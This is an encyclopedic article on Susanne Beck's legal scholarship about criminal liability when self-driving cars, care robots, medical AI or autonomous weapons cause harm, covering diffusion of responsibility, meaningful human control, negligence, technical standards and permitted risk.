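# Susanne Beck on criminal law, robots and electronic personhood

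## Susanne Beck's career and the criminal law terms she works with

Susanne Beck (born 1977) is a German legal scholar who holds the chair of criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and philosophy of law at Leibniz Universität Hannover. Much of her work concerns criminal responsibility when a machine takes part in a decision. The hard cases involve learning systems, which are machines or programs that change their behaviour through data or experience, so that their makers cannot predict each decision. German criminal law punishes individual people, and only for what a court can personally blame them for. Many people influence how a care robot or a self-driving vehicle behaves, and Beck's main claim is that when such a machine injures someone, courts will often find nobody among them whom they can fairly punish.

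According to ZKM's *Susanne Beck*, a biography on the website of the Karlsruhe art and media centre, Beck studied law in Würzburg and at the London School of Economics and trained in Würzburg and Sydney. Before turning to robots, she wrote a doctorate on stem cell research and criminal law, which she finished in 2006. She then worked at UIC, a college in Zhuhai, China. She was a research assistant in Würzburg from 2008 to 2012, and after shorter posts in Gießen, Cologne and Wiesbaden she took the Hannover chair in 2013. She has stayed there since, and KrimDok's *Beck, Susanne 1977-*, a criminology library record last revised in November 2025, gives the post no end date. She also turned down a chair in Frankfurt.

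ZKM lists Beck as a member of the working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics at Plattform Lernende Systeme, the German expert network on AI. Silbersalz, a science and media festival, lists the same membership and describes her as an expert for government and legislature. Neither biography is dated, so her membership is less certain than her university chair.

### From embryos to robots

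In April 2007 Beck sent the Bundestag, the German parliament, a written opinion on the Stem Cell Act, *Stellungnahme zur rechtlichen Bewertung des Stammzellgesetzes* (Beck, 2007). The act then made it a crime to import or use embryonic stem cells without a permit. Beck advised repealing the penalty and keeping the rest of the law as administrative law, for reasons that concerned criminal law more than the ethics of embryo research. She wrote that criminal law traditionally deals with a past act by a single perpetrator who has violated another individual's protected interest, whereas biotechnology is international, moves fast and develops unpredictably. To punish a dangerous act, legislators must describe it precisely in advance, which is hard when nobody yet knows which acts will prove dangerous or even possible.

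She told the committee that, on her reading of the Act as it then stood, a German scientist who gave a foreign colleague tips about a stem cell project over the telephone might commit a crime. She pointed out that punishing help given by telephone makes perfect sense for a murder. She took the apparent absurdity of the same rule for stem cells as a sign that the underlying conduct did not deserve punishment.

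About half of this argument applies to robots. The poor fit between a single-perpetrator model and a technology that many people build together applies very well, as does the trouble with foresight. The dispute about what deserves protection does not apply, because people disagree about whether a cell in a dish has rights but agree that a pedestrian does.

The same opinion also examines how statutes define the beginning of a human being, and this part is the better guide to her later work. Germany had two legal definitions of "embryo" at the same time. The Embryo Protection Act covered a fertilised human egg capable of development, from the moment the nuclei fuse, and any totipotent cell taken from an embryo, meaning a cell that can still grow into a whole individual. The Stem Cell Act covered any human totipotent cell, however it came about. A totipotent cell made by cloning was therefore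 an embryo under the Stem Cell Act but, on Beck's reading, not under the Embryo Protection Act. She added that if "capable of development" includes development that a scientist sets off in the laboratory, every person consists of countless embryos. A criminal court would also need proof that a given cell was totipotent, but nobody could prove this without growing the cell, which the law forbade.

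Beck was meanwhile studying the boundary between people and things from the human side. *Enhancement as a Legal Challenge* (Beck 2007) opened with the British fashion for giving cosmetic surgery at Christmas and the roughly 1.5 million cosmetic operations performed on Americans in 2005, then turned to students who take drugs to think better and the prospect of genetically improved children. Such changes raise the question of how much of a person can be altered or replaced before legal rules written for people no longer fit. In 2010 she published the essay *Roboter, Cyborgs und das Recht* ("Robots, Cyborgs and the Law"), which paired robots with cyborgs, humans who have become part machine.

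A set of lecture slides from Beck's time in Gießen and Würzburg shows most plainly how directly she moved from one field to the other. *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("Sense and Nonsense of Status Questions") opens with a quotation about robots as moral agents, takes the moral status of the embryo as its example of a status question, and then compares animals, embryos, companies and machines. Its scale for animals and embryos runs from no protection, through indirect protection, to individual rights, while the one for companies and machines runs up to the capacity for guilt. Beck was already wary of status questions. She noted that they let lawyers borrow existing rules but also tempt them to apply human categories to things that are not human, and that science fiction has distorted everyone's intuitions about robots. She returned to the problem of proof in a December 2010 talk at the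 Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB), where she imagined a robot that reports being aware of itself and asked whether that would prove anything.

### The Würzburg research centre

Beck returned to Würzburg in 2008 and joined the chair of Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer who was building up the field in Germany. In 2010 Hilgendorf and the robotics engineer Klaus Schilling won a grant of 200,000 euros from the German Research Foundation for the project "Robotik und Recht" (robotics and law), on which Beck worked. Universität Würzburg's *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010) announced the project with the example of an elderly man who lets his self-driving wheelchair take him shopping. The wheelchair swerves around an obstacle and knocks down a cyclist, who suffers serious head injuries. The example raises the question of whether the man, the manufacturer or the programmer is responsible.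 Würzburg researchers were developing such a wheelchair and had to insure it as a moped, because insurers had no category for a vehicle that drives itself.

Beck contributed a cyborg case to the same announcement. Some Parkinson's patients have a brain pacemaker, an implant that eases their symptoms with electrical pulses, and in some of them it also increases the sex drive. Beck asked whether a court can hold such a patient responsible if he sexually coerces someone. She also asked whether the state may implant the device in sex offenders to reduce their sex drive.

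The research centre RobotRecht grew out of this project the same year. Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020), in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, the volume for its tenth anniversary, call it the first institution of its kind in Germany and describe a group of about ten doctoral students under Hilgendorf. The centre first worked on the licensing of robots and liability for them, and soon added automated driving, working with Audi and later with Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler. Beck and colleagues say it aims to develop proven law so that it favours innovation, and to set limits to technology where necessary. Because the centre works so closely with manufacturers, it has an obvious interest in the first aim. That interest is relevant when German scholars from this circle discuss how much risk manufacturers may impose.

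Hilgendorf and Beck edit the centre's book series, also called "Robotik und Recht", with the publisher Nomos. The first volume, *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* (2012) ("Beyond Human and Machine"), is a 164-page collection of conference papers that Beck edited. By 2020 the series had reached volume 20. The publisher's blurb for the first volume, which the bookseller Alibris reproduces, mentions robots alongside "machinised" people. The papers cover topics from the free will of robots to the place of cyborgs in the constitutional order, including whether responsibility and guilt can apply to machines at all.

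Beck first wrote about robots and the law in a 2009 article, *Grundlegende Fragen zum rechtlichen Umgang mit der Robotik* ("Basic Questions on the Legal Treatment of Robotics"). She set out her early programme at length in her JDZB talk in Berlin, published as *Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?* ("Do We Need a Robot Law?"). Her answer is mostly no, and she proposes applying existing law field by field and adding rules where it has gaps. In her view, private law needs clearer rules on who pays. Public law needs licensing procedures and rules for police who search or take over a robot through its internet connection, a possibility few people had considered in 2010. She argues that this would intrude on the owner's rights more than ordinary online surveillance, partly because nobody can predict how the robot will react.

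In the talk, she is as reluctant as she was in 2007 to use law against a whole technology. Robots that serve as friends and lovers might estrange people from one another, but she considers a general ban unrealistic and wants legislators to focus on harm to individual rights. She also touches on the electronic person, a proposed legal status for machines.

### From a road accident to a conviction

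The criminal law part of the talk takes up barely two pages and assumes readers know the steps a German court follows to get from harm to punishment. Suppose, for example, that a driver looks at her phone as she approaches a crossing, hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. The court would consider negligent bodily injury under section 229 of the Criminal Code, or negligent killing under section 222 if the cyclist dies. The driver goes unpunished if the case fails at any step.

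A crime requires a human act, which German lawyers broadly understand as conduct that the will can control. A driver who loses consciousness in a seizure does not act when her foot presses the pedal. But if she knew about her epilepsy, the court can consider her earlier decision to drive. Scholars have long disagreed about the exact theory of the act, and the dispute now matters for machines. Schiemann (2026), reviewing a book by Möllenbeck on criminal law for machines, reports that criminal law scholars use these theories to rule out an AI as a perpetrator. Möllenbeck sees good reasons to treat an AI's activity as equivalent to a human act, but that would satisfy only the act requirement.

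The act must also have caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. This test alone covers far too many people, including the car's manufacturer and the friend who sent the message, since without either of them there would have been no accident. Lawyers therefore add objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*), the test of whether a harmful result counts as the work of a given person. The driver must have created a legally disapproved danger, and the broken leg must result from that very danger. Suppose the cyclist shot out from behind a van so suddenly that an attentive driver would have hit him too. The driver still broke a rule by looking at her phone, but the injury does not follow from that breach, so the court cannot attribute it to her.

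A person acts with intent if they want the result, or if they see it as possible and accept it. Most careless drivers don't act with intent, because they trust that nothing will happen. Beck considers how intent applies to armed guard robots. German lawyers treat someone who sets up a spring gun as deciding to shoot the intruder when they set it up, and the owner of an armed robot could be treated the same way. Beck hesitates because a spring gun has far less room for decision than a robot, and a robot may shoot because of a programming error or false information it has picked up.

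A person who does not intend harm can still be negligent if they cause foreseeable harm by failing to take the care that the law requires. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonable person in the same role and situation. A reasonable driver, for example, watches the road. Even careful driving creates some danger, but this is a permitted risk, which society accepts for the sake of traffic. In practice, the question of whether someone took enough care overlaps with the question of attribution, because the dangers the law disapproves of are usually those created by carelessness. Negligence is also punishable only where a statute expressly says so, and no statute generally does so for property damage. A driver who carelessly dents a parked car therefore owes its owner money but has not committed criminal damage.

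The last step is culpability (*Schuld*), the personal blameworthiness that German law requires for punishment. Before reaching it, a court checks for a justification such as self-defence, which rarely matters in traffic. The court then considers this particular driver rather than a reasonable one. Someone in an acute psychosis may act, and may drive far below the standard, yet bear no blame because she could not understand that she was doing wrong or could not act on that understanding. Beck's patient with the brain pacemaker also raises the question of culpability. He acts intentionally, but the urge that moved him may not leave enough room for blame.

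All of this must be proved, and if reasonable doubt remains about any step, the court must decide for the accused. The Bavarian constitutional court has given this rule constitutional rank. In the JDZB talk, Beck says that for robots this means it must be clearly provable that a specific person's breach of a specific duty led to the specific harm.

### How civil liability differs

The cyclist with the broken leg has a much easier case in a civil court, because civil liability exists to compensate the victim. The keeper of a car in Germany is in principle liable for accidents it causes even if nobody did anything wrong, and compulsory insurance pays, so the cyclist need not show that the driver was looking at her phone. A court can also divide the damages between a manufacturer and a user, and an insurer can spread them over thousands of customers. A criminal sentence cannot be shared in this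 way. Each accused person must meet every requirement for criminal liability through their own conduct, and insurance cannot cover a prison term. Legislators also cannot simply copy the car keeper's liability into the Criminal Code because, as Schiemann notes, criminal liability without fault conflicts with the culpability principle.

Beck does not think that civil law had solved the problem of liability for robots in 2010. Product liability rules put much of the burden of proof on the producer, which she finds inappropriate because how a robot works depends on many things the producer cannot control, including what its user teaches it. She considers treating the user like the keeper of an animal, but objects that this could hide how far researchers and producers were also at fault. Special insurance might help, if insurers will accept risks that they cannot calculate, and so might a public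 register showing each robot's insurance cover and degree of autonomy. Legislators can settle these design problems if they are willing to make others pay for the solutions.

She has no such list for criminal law. In the case of the wheelchair and the cyclist, somebody's insurance could eventually pay for the head injuries, but a prosecutor would still have to prove a particular breach by the old man, the manufacturer or the programmer. Beck expects prosecutors will seldom manage this. She calls the result unfair because people can escape responsibility by using a device that leaves no one provably at fault. She considers it just as wrong to punish people for a robot's decision they could not have prevented. She named this problem the diffusion of responsibility, and the term appears in the title of her 2020 article, *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung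 und Lernende Systeme*.

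## Why responsibility spreads when people decide together with machines

Beck uses "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that responsibility for an injury spreads over so many people and machines that a court can hardly assign it to any one person. The phrase appears in the title of her 2014 essay "Dealing with the Diffusion of Legal Responsibility", and the University of Hamburg (2019) announced a lecture of hers on the same theme.

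Diffusion does not always lead to a responsibility gap, where someone suffers harm but the law can properly hold nobody responsible. Bleher and Braun, writing about AI systems that support clinical decisions, describe diffusion as a situation in which several agents might be responsible. A gap arises only when all of them are ruled out.

Beck's chapter in *Digitization and the Law*, edited by Hilgendorf and Feldle (2018), cites four ways the law could respond from the 2014 essay. The law could make one party, such as the user, liable for whatever the robot does, hold only the person who provably made a mistake liable, combine everyone behind the robot into a new legal entity, or let society bear the damage. Beck says German law already took the first approach to parking sensors, and cites a 2007 judgment from Munich. Only the rule about provable mistakes carries over easily to criminal law,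 since the others are ways of deciding who pays.

### What the machine adds

Criminal law has long dealt with harms that many people cause together, and Beck does not present such harms as new. In one of the two cases in her 2020 article, a man posts a shirtless photo on Instagram and suffers because so many users mock him. Beck still holds the users responsible. Distance and anonymity may lower their inhibitions, which could count in their favour at sentencing, but the wrong is worse because the insults stay online. She finds such problems comparable to other kinds of collective action, and says much the same about the many people who design and build any complicated product.

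Machines now take part in decisions. They discard some options before a person sees them, and their suggestions bias the person's choice. Nobody can predict what a learning system will do in a particular situation or establish afterwards what its decision was based on. Beck therefore expects attempts to prove a mistake to fail often. Even when a mistake is proved, she adds, the human and machine contributions may be so interwoven that the result no longer looks like the human's work.

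Proving what went wrong is a separate problem from deciding who is responsible. Better records might make proof easier, since a log of what the sensors registered and what the software did with that data could reveal a mistake. But even a perfect log would not settle whether a person who had three seconds to react to a machine's proposal really made the decision.

### The taxi and the white lorry

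In Beck's example, a programmer at a manufacturer of self-driving cars writes the software for one of them. The approval office tests the car, the manufacturer delivers it to its owner, and a taxi driver takes it out. He trusts the car and watches a film. A white lorry is standing across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin, and the car's sensors do not respond. The programmer had never thought of this possibility. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian on the pavement.

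After a crash, the driver is the obvious suspect. In her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, Beck recalls that the debate over a fatal Tesla crash calmed down once it emerged that the driver had been inattentive. American regulators cleared the system, which required the driver's attention at all times. In the 2020 article, she warns that when many people contribute to a harm, investigators tend to concentrate on a few of them, because the evidence is easier to get or the public effect is greater. She regards that choice as an important step in assigning blame and wants lawyers to scrutinise it. Her list of possible defendants includes the researcher, the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user.

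A court would first need a human act. Beck says that a person asleep in a car that has taken over every driving function does not "drive". Nor does the user act when the car stops at a red light the user wants to cross. The sleeper may still be guilty of an omission, but only if he had a duty to intervene in that situation. The taxi driver is awake, but this makes little difference if the car is doing all the driving. He controls whether he watches the film, but that affects his liability for what happened to the pedestrian only if he had a duty to watch the road instead. Beck does not say how much supervision this car required or whether the driver is guilty.

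If he did have such a duty, the court would ask whether the injury can be attributed to him, since an attentive driver might also have been too late. Beck, citing a February 2017 article on the German news site Zeit Online, reports that someone supervising a largely self-driving car needs 6 to 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 83 metres in 6 seconds and about 360 metres in 26. Proving that the driver was watching a film would therefore not prove that watching the road would have spared the pedestrian. Much depends on how early he could have seen the lorry, which the case does not specify.

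The main question for the people who made the car is negligence, meaning whether they should have foreseen a sunlit white tarpaulin and tested for it. The case illustrates the trouble with foresight well, but it is a poorer example of a machine whose decisions nobody can reconstruct, because we know exactly why this car failed.

### How hard it is to overrule a machine

Beck offers a general rule for objective attribution, the question of whether a harmful result is the work of the person who used the machine. The harder it is, psychologically and physically, for that person to decide against the machine, the more readily a court should deny attribution. The rule does not apply where the person keeps significant control over the machine and so over the decision. Beck suggests that lawyers work through different forms of human-machine cooperation that engineers can build, where they can draw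 on empirical findings about how people behave.

Her strongest example is content moderation. According to the 2020 article, Facebook employees had three seconds to classify a post as hate speech or otherwise forbidden, and they saw the post without its context. Beck gives no source for the three-second figure. Such an employee is a human in the loop, a person who must approve or supervise a machine's decision. Beck thinks this role becomes merely symbolic when the person has hardly any time to react, when the machine's suggestions are opaque, or when contradicting the machine takes unusual resolve.

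The same pressures also matter when a court assesses culpability. Beck considers two German theories of guilt. Günther Jakobs asks whether offenders fell short of what society expects of someone in their role, and requires that they had an alternative. Claus Roxin asks whether they were mentally and physically able to respond to the law's demands. Beck concludes from both that society cannot expect people to do more than they can. A court could therefore attribute the injury to the user and still excuse them.

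Beck's rule is sensible, but it treats responsibility as a matter of degree, and a criminal court must answer yes or no. Beck does not say how high the obstacle must be. The rule also makes users less responsible the more a manufacturer's design discourages them from intervening. That seems right only if a court can then examine the design itself, and Beck does say that the programmer or producer may be the proper defendant, depending on the circumstances.

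A medical case is a harder test of the rule than the taxi. In *Intelligent Agents and the Law*, a set of lecture slides, Beck describes a radiologist who chooses a diagnosis from a program's suggestions. The diagnosis is wrong, so the patient receives the wrong therapy and suffers bodily harm. The program did not suggest the right diagnosis because its data on that diagnosis were biased and mostly wrong, and nobody can find out afterwards why. The radiologist did not think of the right diagnosis because it was missing from the suggestions. Without the program she might have, since it is part of her everyday practice.

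The slides give no verdict on the radiologist. Beck's rule measures how hard it is to decide against a machine, and under it she looks more responsible than a driver with seconds to react. As far as we know from the case, nothing physically stopped her from examining the image again, and nobody was rushing her. But she didn't know there was anything to decide against. Beck's remark that machines discard options in advance describes her position better. A court would have to ask whether she knew, or should have known, that the list could be incomplete, and whether she had to form her own view before consulting it. The diagnosis was routine for her, which shows both that she had the skill to correct the program and how strongly the program had narrowed her attention.

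In the slides, Beck asks whether the law should make the human in the loop a scapegoat, and answers that applying existing concepts to that person will often be the wrong solution. Beck, Faber and Gerndt (2023) write in *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI und Robotik in Medizin und Pflege*, an article on AI and robotics in medicine and care, that attributing a system's behaviour to whoever decides last is practical, but often reduces that person to a symbolic "liability servant" who carries the technology's risks alone. They discuss systems that monitor vital functions or examine tissue samples, and beds that help patients move early with fewer staff. Some of these machines keep learning after approval, so the system that injures a patient may differ from the one the authority examined.

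In elderly care, there may be no human making the final decision. Beck's 2020 article mentions software that decides whether to call an emergency doctor when a monitored old person stops responding. If the software fails to call, no nurse has approved that decision, so a prosecutor would have to look to whoever chose, installed or maintained the software. *Recht und Ethik in der Pflegerobotik*, a German overview of the law and ethics of care robots, also warns of liability gaps in both tort and criminal law.

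### Meaningful human control

In her later work, Beck asks when it becomes fair to blame the last human. She returned to the subject in *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme* (2023), an article on learning systems that the KrimDok catalogue indexes under both attribution and "meaningful human control". The second term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and means, roughly, that a person can really influence what a system does rather than just press a button.

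Beck and Barlag (2024), in *Humanity in War?*, explain why the usual requirements for guilt do not guarantee this. Causation is satisfied if the operator's contribution was necessary, and pressing the firing button is enough. The intent requirement does not account for the operator's reluctance to contradict the machine or the lack of time to think. An operator can therefore cause a death intentionally, in the legal sense, even when their ability to decide is severely limited. Beck and Barlag conclude that criminal responsibility also needs effective control.

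Beck and Barlag also explain the psychological obstacle. Operators who reject a machine's proposal know that they will have to justify themselves if the machine turns out to have been right. They are also prone to automation bias, an excessive trust in a machine's results. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that searches large amounts of data for possible human targets. The Israeli military insists that Lavender only assists analysts, but Beck and Barlag reply that one can hardly expect an extensive human review of its findings.

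There is no agreed test for meaningful control. Beck and Barlag report that the researcher Jonathan Kwik proposed five elements, including knowledge of how the weapon works, the ability to interrupt it, and predictable behaviour. They also report that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed giving the human three roles, one of them as an "accountability attractor" who meets the legal requirements for accountability. Without real control, a person in that role is very close to Beck's scapegoat.

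Medicine has no settled test for meaningful human control either. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed the literature and found no robust concept of it for health. They propose looking at how institutions enable, exercise and evaluate control. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) still recommends the concept for AI-assisted care, and calls the EU's AI Act necessary but insufficient. So meaningful control gives Beck a good statement of what fair blame requires, but so far it would be little help to a judge deciding the radiologist's case.

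### Why choosing the machine is not enough

Beck argues that users should not remain criminally responsible for a machine's every wrong decision, even though they chose to rely on it, just as the taxi driver chose to watch a film and somebody decided to put the car on the road. People use such machines to make up for their own limits and to free themselves of part of the work, and they would lose that relief if they had to check everything. The driver of a self-driving car would have to concentrate throughout the journey, which is harder when sitting passively for hours than when steering. The demand is even stranger for technology built to prevent offences, such as a car that will not run a red light, because users would have to supervise a device meant to correct them.

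Beck says that society would have to accept this pointlessness if blaming the user were otherwise convincing. She denies that it is, because in most cases the machine primarily produces the result. In her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, she adds that the user's choice may not be free. A taxi driver's job may depend on using the car, and he may not understand it well enough.

These arguments show that users need not answer for every error, but users may still have to answer for some. A private owner who buys the car for comfort has no employer to blame, and a driver who ignores an express duty to supervise has made a different choice from one who merely accepts a job. German law generally lets people who work together rely on each other to act lawfully, but in the 2018 chapter Beck doubts that this principle can extend to machines, because they are still too unknown and unpredictable. Her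 user is therefore not entitled to trust the machine like a colleague, yet does not bear full responsibility for using it. That position is defensible, though how much responsibility a user bears then depends mostly on the facts of each case.

The problem is harder with brain technology. The 2020 article returns to the patient whose brain pacemaker may lead to an offence. German lawyers have a doctrine, *actio libera in causa*, for people who cause their own incapacity, for example by getting drunk. It moves the blame back to when they still had control, which for the patient would be when he switched the device on. Beck objects that he did so for a good reason, to relieve an illness. She suggests that he might instead be responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions at that point.

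With brain-computer interfaces, there may be no such earlier moment to fall back on. Beck imagines people steered through an interface, possibly by another person's brain, or several connected brains producing one movement together. If nobody can determine whose brain signals led to the movement, a court cannot say who acted, let alone attribute the injury to anyone. Beck accepts that criminal law may have to adapt, but warns that changing too much could weaken its core.

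Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, are stricter with the people behind the machine. They use "operator" to mean the robot's producer, programmer or owner, so their argument is not about a driver who merely supervises. They reject an operator's defence that the robot acted on its own. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why the tiger is kept in a cage.

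Gless and colleagues also consider whether a robot's behaviour can break the chain of attribution, as another person's act sometimes does. If a careless driver injures someone who then dies because an arsonist sets fire to the hospital, the death may no longer be attributable to the driver. A self-driving car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement might seem to break the chain in the same way. They give two reasons against a general exemption for operators. The swerve may result from negligent programming, and since nobody can punish the robot, an exemption could leave a responsibility gap and reduce public support for robots.

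The first reason is a good argument for investigating the programming. The second is a weaker argument about guilt, because the need for someone to answer for an injury does not make a particular programmer blameworthy. Gless and colleagues disagree with Beck less than it seems. Beck concentrates on the human on board, whereas they leave that person to ordinary criminal law doctrine, which they expect to be easier to apply there. A court could decline to attribute the injury to the taxi driver and still convict a careless manufacturer, which would leave no gap in responsibility.

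### Whether diffusion exists at all

Several German authors doubt that diffusion of responsibility occurs at all. In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of Quarck's dissertation on AI in criminal law, Spilgies (2026) calls such doubts frequent and cites Ziemann (2013), Lohmann (2021), Schäfer (2024) and Wohlers (2024). Spilgies does not give their reasons, but criticises Quarck for ignoring these doubts and for not asking how often the problem arises in practice.

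Quarck finds diffusion where manufacturers, programmers and users have all met their duties of care, so that permitted risk protects them from punishment. This version is open to doubt because, if nobody did anything wrong, the injury may simply be an accident, and criminal law has never assigned a culprit to every accident. Beck's version is harder to dismiss because it also covers people who may have made a mistake that nobody can prove, and people whose choices a machine has narrowed. Failures of proof are familiar from other trials, so the cases of narrowed choice are her most distinctive contribution. She supports them with hypothetical examples, but does not count how many prosecutions have failed because a machine narrowed someone's choices.

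Spilgies also attacks Quarck's argument that the AI itself should be punished because unpunished harm by machines would erode confidence in the law. Spilgies replies that the argument assumes what Quarck needs to prove, and that the same reasoning could justify punishing children. People may not see a machine's malfunction as a challenge to the law. Beck writes, more cautiously, that a lack of personal responsibility can unsettle society, and that compensation may not fully answer the wrong done to a victim. She suggests that legislators might attach criminal liability to creating certain situations, or to interests and positions of power, if liability can be reconstructed this way at all. She cites no study that shows whether the public would lose confidence in the law without such liability.

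## When a maker or user is negligent and when a risk is permitted

Hardly anyone who builds or uses a self-driving car wants it to injure a pedestrian, so criminal cases about learning systems will mostly concern negligence. In her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, Beck says that a negligence charge can arise from any stage in a robot's life, including research. In the taxi case, the programmer had never thought of the sunlit lorry tarpaulin that the car's sensors missed. A court would have to decide whether he should have thought of it, whether he took the care his job required, and whether society accepts the remaining danger.

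### What a programmer has to foresee

A company that puts thousands of self-driving cars on the road can be certain that one of them will eventually hurt someone, but it cannot say where or how. Beck points out that the more autonomous and dangerous a system is, the easier it is to predict that it will eventually injure someone, but the harder it is to predict the particular accident. She attributes that difficulty to complex neural networks and to people's lack of experience with such tools. Experience will grow, so part of the problem may be temporary.

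Lawyers therefore have to decide how specifically a person must have foreseen the harm. If foreseeing the general risk is enough, the programmer, manufacturer, seller and owner all foresaw it, because they all know that cars crash. Foreseeability would then no longer separate careless people from careful ones, and Beck warns that the threat of prosecution could stop people from making or using such systems.

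If a conviction required foreseeing a white tarpaulin in bright sun, the programmer would go free, and so would almost every other programmer, because the accidents that still happen after testing are usually the ones nobody thought of. Beck wants courts to consider how probable, serious and specific the harm was in each case, rather than choose either extreme.

That is sensible, but a lot then depends on how a court describes the accident. Few people would predict a sunlit white tarpaulin across the road, but an engineer who works on sensors could reasonably be expected to consider a large pale object in glare. In ordinary negligence cases, German courts already require only that a defendant be able to foresee the broad course of events, not every particular.

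*Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (Fateh-Moghadam 2019), an article on criminal responsibility for innovation, offers a more practical approach. Fateh-Moghadam, a law professor in Basel, looks for typical development mistakes, such as a faulty model, badly chosen training data or a poor safety evaluation. He considers these classic production errors, whose dangers developers can usually recognise from the start. If the programmer's team never tested the sensors in glare, a court could examine that omission without asking whether anyone had imagined the lorry.

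The prosecutor would still have to prove that proper work would have prevented the collision. Fateh-Moghadam concedes that this is difficult for machine learning, because it is hard to establish how a carefully programmed system would have behaved. It is easier to prove in the taxi case than in most, because engineers could put a white tarpaulin in the sun and see whether better sensors detect it.

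The choice between general and specific foresight is starker for autonomous weapons. In the 2018 chapter, Beck says it seems almost unavoidable that military robots will harm some people unjustifiably. If foreseeing that general risk is enough for negligence, a commander could be charged over the first civilian such a weapon wrongly kills, however carefully the commander used it. If negligence requires foreseeing the particular death, the commander could deploy the same weapon repeatedly, and each wrongful killing would count as unforeseen. That defence ought to weaken after the first few deaths, since each one makes the next easier to foresee.

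Beck finds it "more than plausible" to use robots where they react faster, manage risks better and spare the lives of human helpers, and her examples include war, natural disasters and police work. She adds that lawyers must discuss when it is proportionate to use a machine that nobody fully controls. To get around the problem of foresight, Fateh-Moghadam suggests that legislators could forbid people to delegate certain decisions to AI, such as those about life and death. He gives a ban on autonomous weapons as an example. A prosecutor would then have to prove the forbidden delegation, but not that anyone foresaw a particular victim.

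### Technical standards as evidence of care

A programmer who took enough care is not negligent, even if the accident was foreseeable. Courts often look to technical standards for evidence of what a reasonable person in the field would do. The main ones come from ISO, the international standards organisation, and DIN, its German counterpart. Beck found few that dealt with learning machines. She cites ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, but neither would help much in a case about a taxi. A court would then have to ask how a reasonable programmer would have behaved, and Beck thinks this test gives little guidance while the technology is still developing and its risks are largely unknown.

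ISO 21448, published in 2022, has since closed some of this gap. It covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's sensors reach their limits although nothing in the car is broken, roughly as happened with the tarpaulin. The EU's AI Act helps less with Beck's two main examples. As adopted in 2024, it exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to the separate rules on vehicle approval.

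Beck treats any technical standard as evidence only, so better standards would not remove her objection. In her chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, she quotes DIN's own description of standards as "strategic instruments in competition". DIN also mentions the protection of society, but Beck concludes that the people who write standards pursue economic advantages too. She cites a 1987 article by Gusy, which reports that empirical studies found standards favour market leaders over other firms and providers over consumers. That evidence is old and does not concern robots. Beck also objects that standards bodies often lack democratic legitimacy and transparency, and that they generally have civil liability in mind.

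Beck thinks that when a court convicts someone of a crime, it also tells society that the person broke a rule everyone is supposed to share. Companies cannot create such a rule by writing down what suits them. But she does not dismiss a standard just because industry helped write it. Society depends on research, business and the health system, and she thinks it would be inconsistent to rely on them while rejecting all their norms. She admits it is hard to say when their interests have distorted a standard too far. She suggests that lawyers might work with the standards bodies to improve both the rules and how they are made.

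Suppose the taxi programmer followed a standard that did not require a test in glare, but the court finds that a reasonable programmer would have run one anyway. Following the standard would not show that he took enough care, but the court might still find him not culpable because of it. Beck notes that negligence requires at least a potential sense of right and wrong, so an unavoidable mistake about what the law allows can rule out negligence. She thinks this applies especially to researchers and programmers who do not profit directly from the robot's use, and whose colleagues are all convinced that meeting the standard is enough.

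This is fair to the programmer, but it risks letting an industry excuse its members because they share a false belief. Much depends on whether the mistake was unavoidable. Beck calls some existing standards vague and incomplete. A programmer who notices that a standard ignores a known danger can hardly claim that he could not have known better, and a manufacturer that helped write the standard has an even weaker excuse.

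### Whether anyone may rely on the machine

The principle of reliance allows the taxi driver to assume that the approval office tested the car properly. Beck doubts that the driver may trust the car itself in the same way. Fateh-Moghadam goes further and says the driver may not, because a learning system is not a responsible person.

Fateh-Moghadam compares a learning robot to a dangerous animal. In 1987 the Bavarian Supreme Court held that an animal is a source of danger because its behaviour is not guided by reason and is generally unpredictable. Whoever controls the area where the danger lies must answer for it. Fateh-Moghadam concludes that the operator of a learning care robot must first ask whether a robot may do the task unsupervised, and then keep checking that it does the work properly and step in when it develops badly.

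This is hard to reconcile with Beck's view that users would gain nothing from a machine they had to check all the time. The conflict is smaller if a care home inspects its robot regularly without a nurse having to watch every movement. Fateh-Moghadam does not say how close the supervision must be.

German legislators have chosen a middle course for cars. A 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while an approved automated system is driving. Under section 1b, they had to stay alert enough to take over at once when the system prompted them to, or when obvious circumstances showed that it could no longer be used as intended. Watching a film is therefore not automatically careless. If the taxi had such a system and it gave no warning, the court would have to ask whether the driver should have noticed that something was wrong. The amendment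 also treats the person who switches the system on as the driver, even though that person is not steering. In 2021 the Bundestag added rules for cars that need no driver within approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch such a car off remotely.

### Which risks society permits

Beck doubts that foreseeability and technical standards can settle most of these cases. In the 2018 chapter, she suggests relying more on permitted risk, which she calls "admissible risk" in English. Society would negotiate, for each area of life, whether people may use robots and on what conditions. Anyone who kept to those conditions would not be criminally responsible for the consequences.

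Beck says the amount of risk permitted should depend on factors such as how useful the system is, who benefits, how well the people involved can control it, and whether they have used every conceivable means of reducing the risk. It should also depend on who is in danger. If only people who chose the risk can get hurt, the limit is the risk they accepted. Society has to set a lower limit when bystanders can get hurt.

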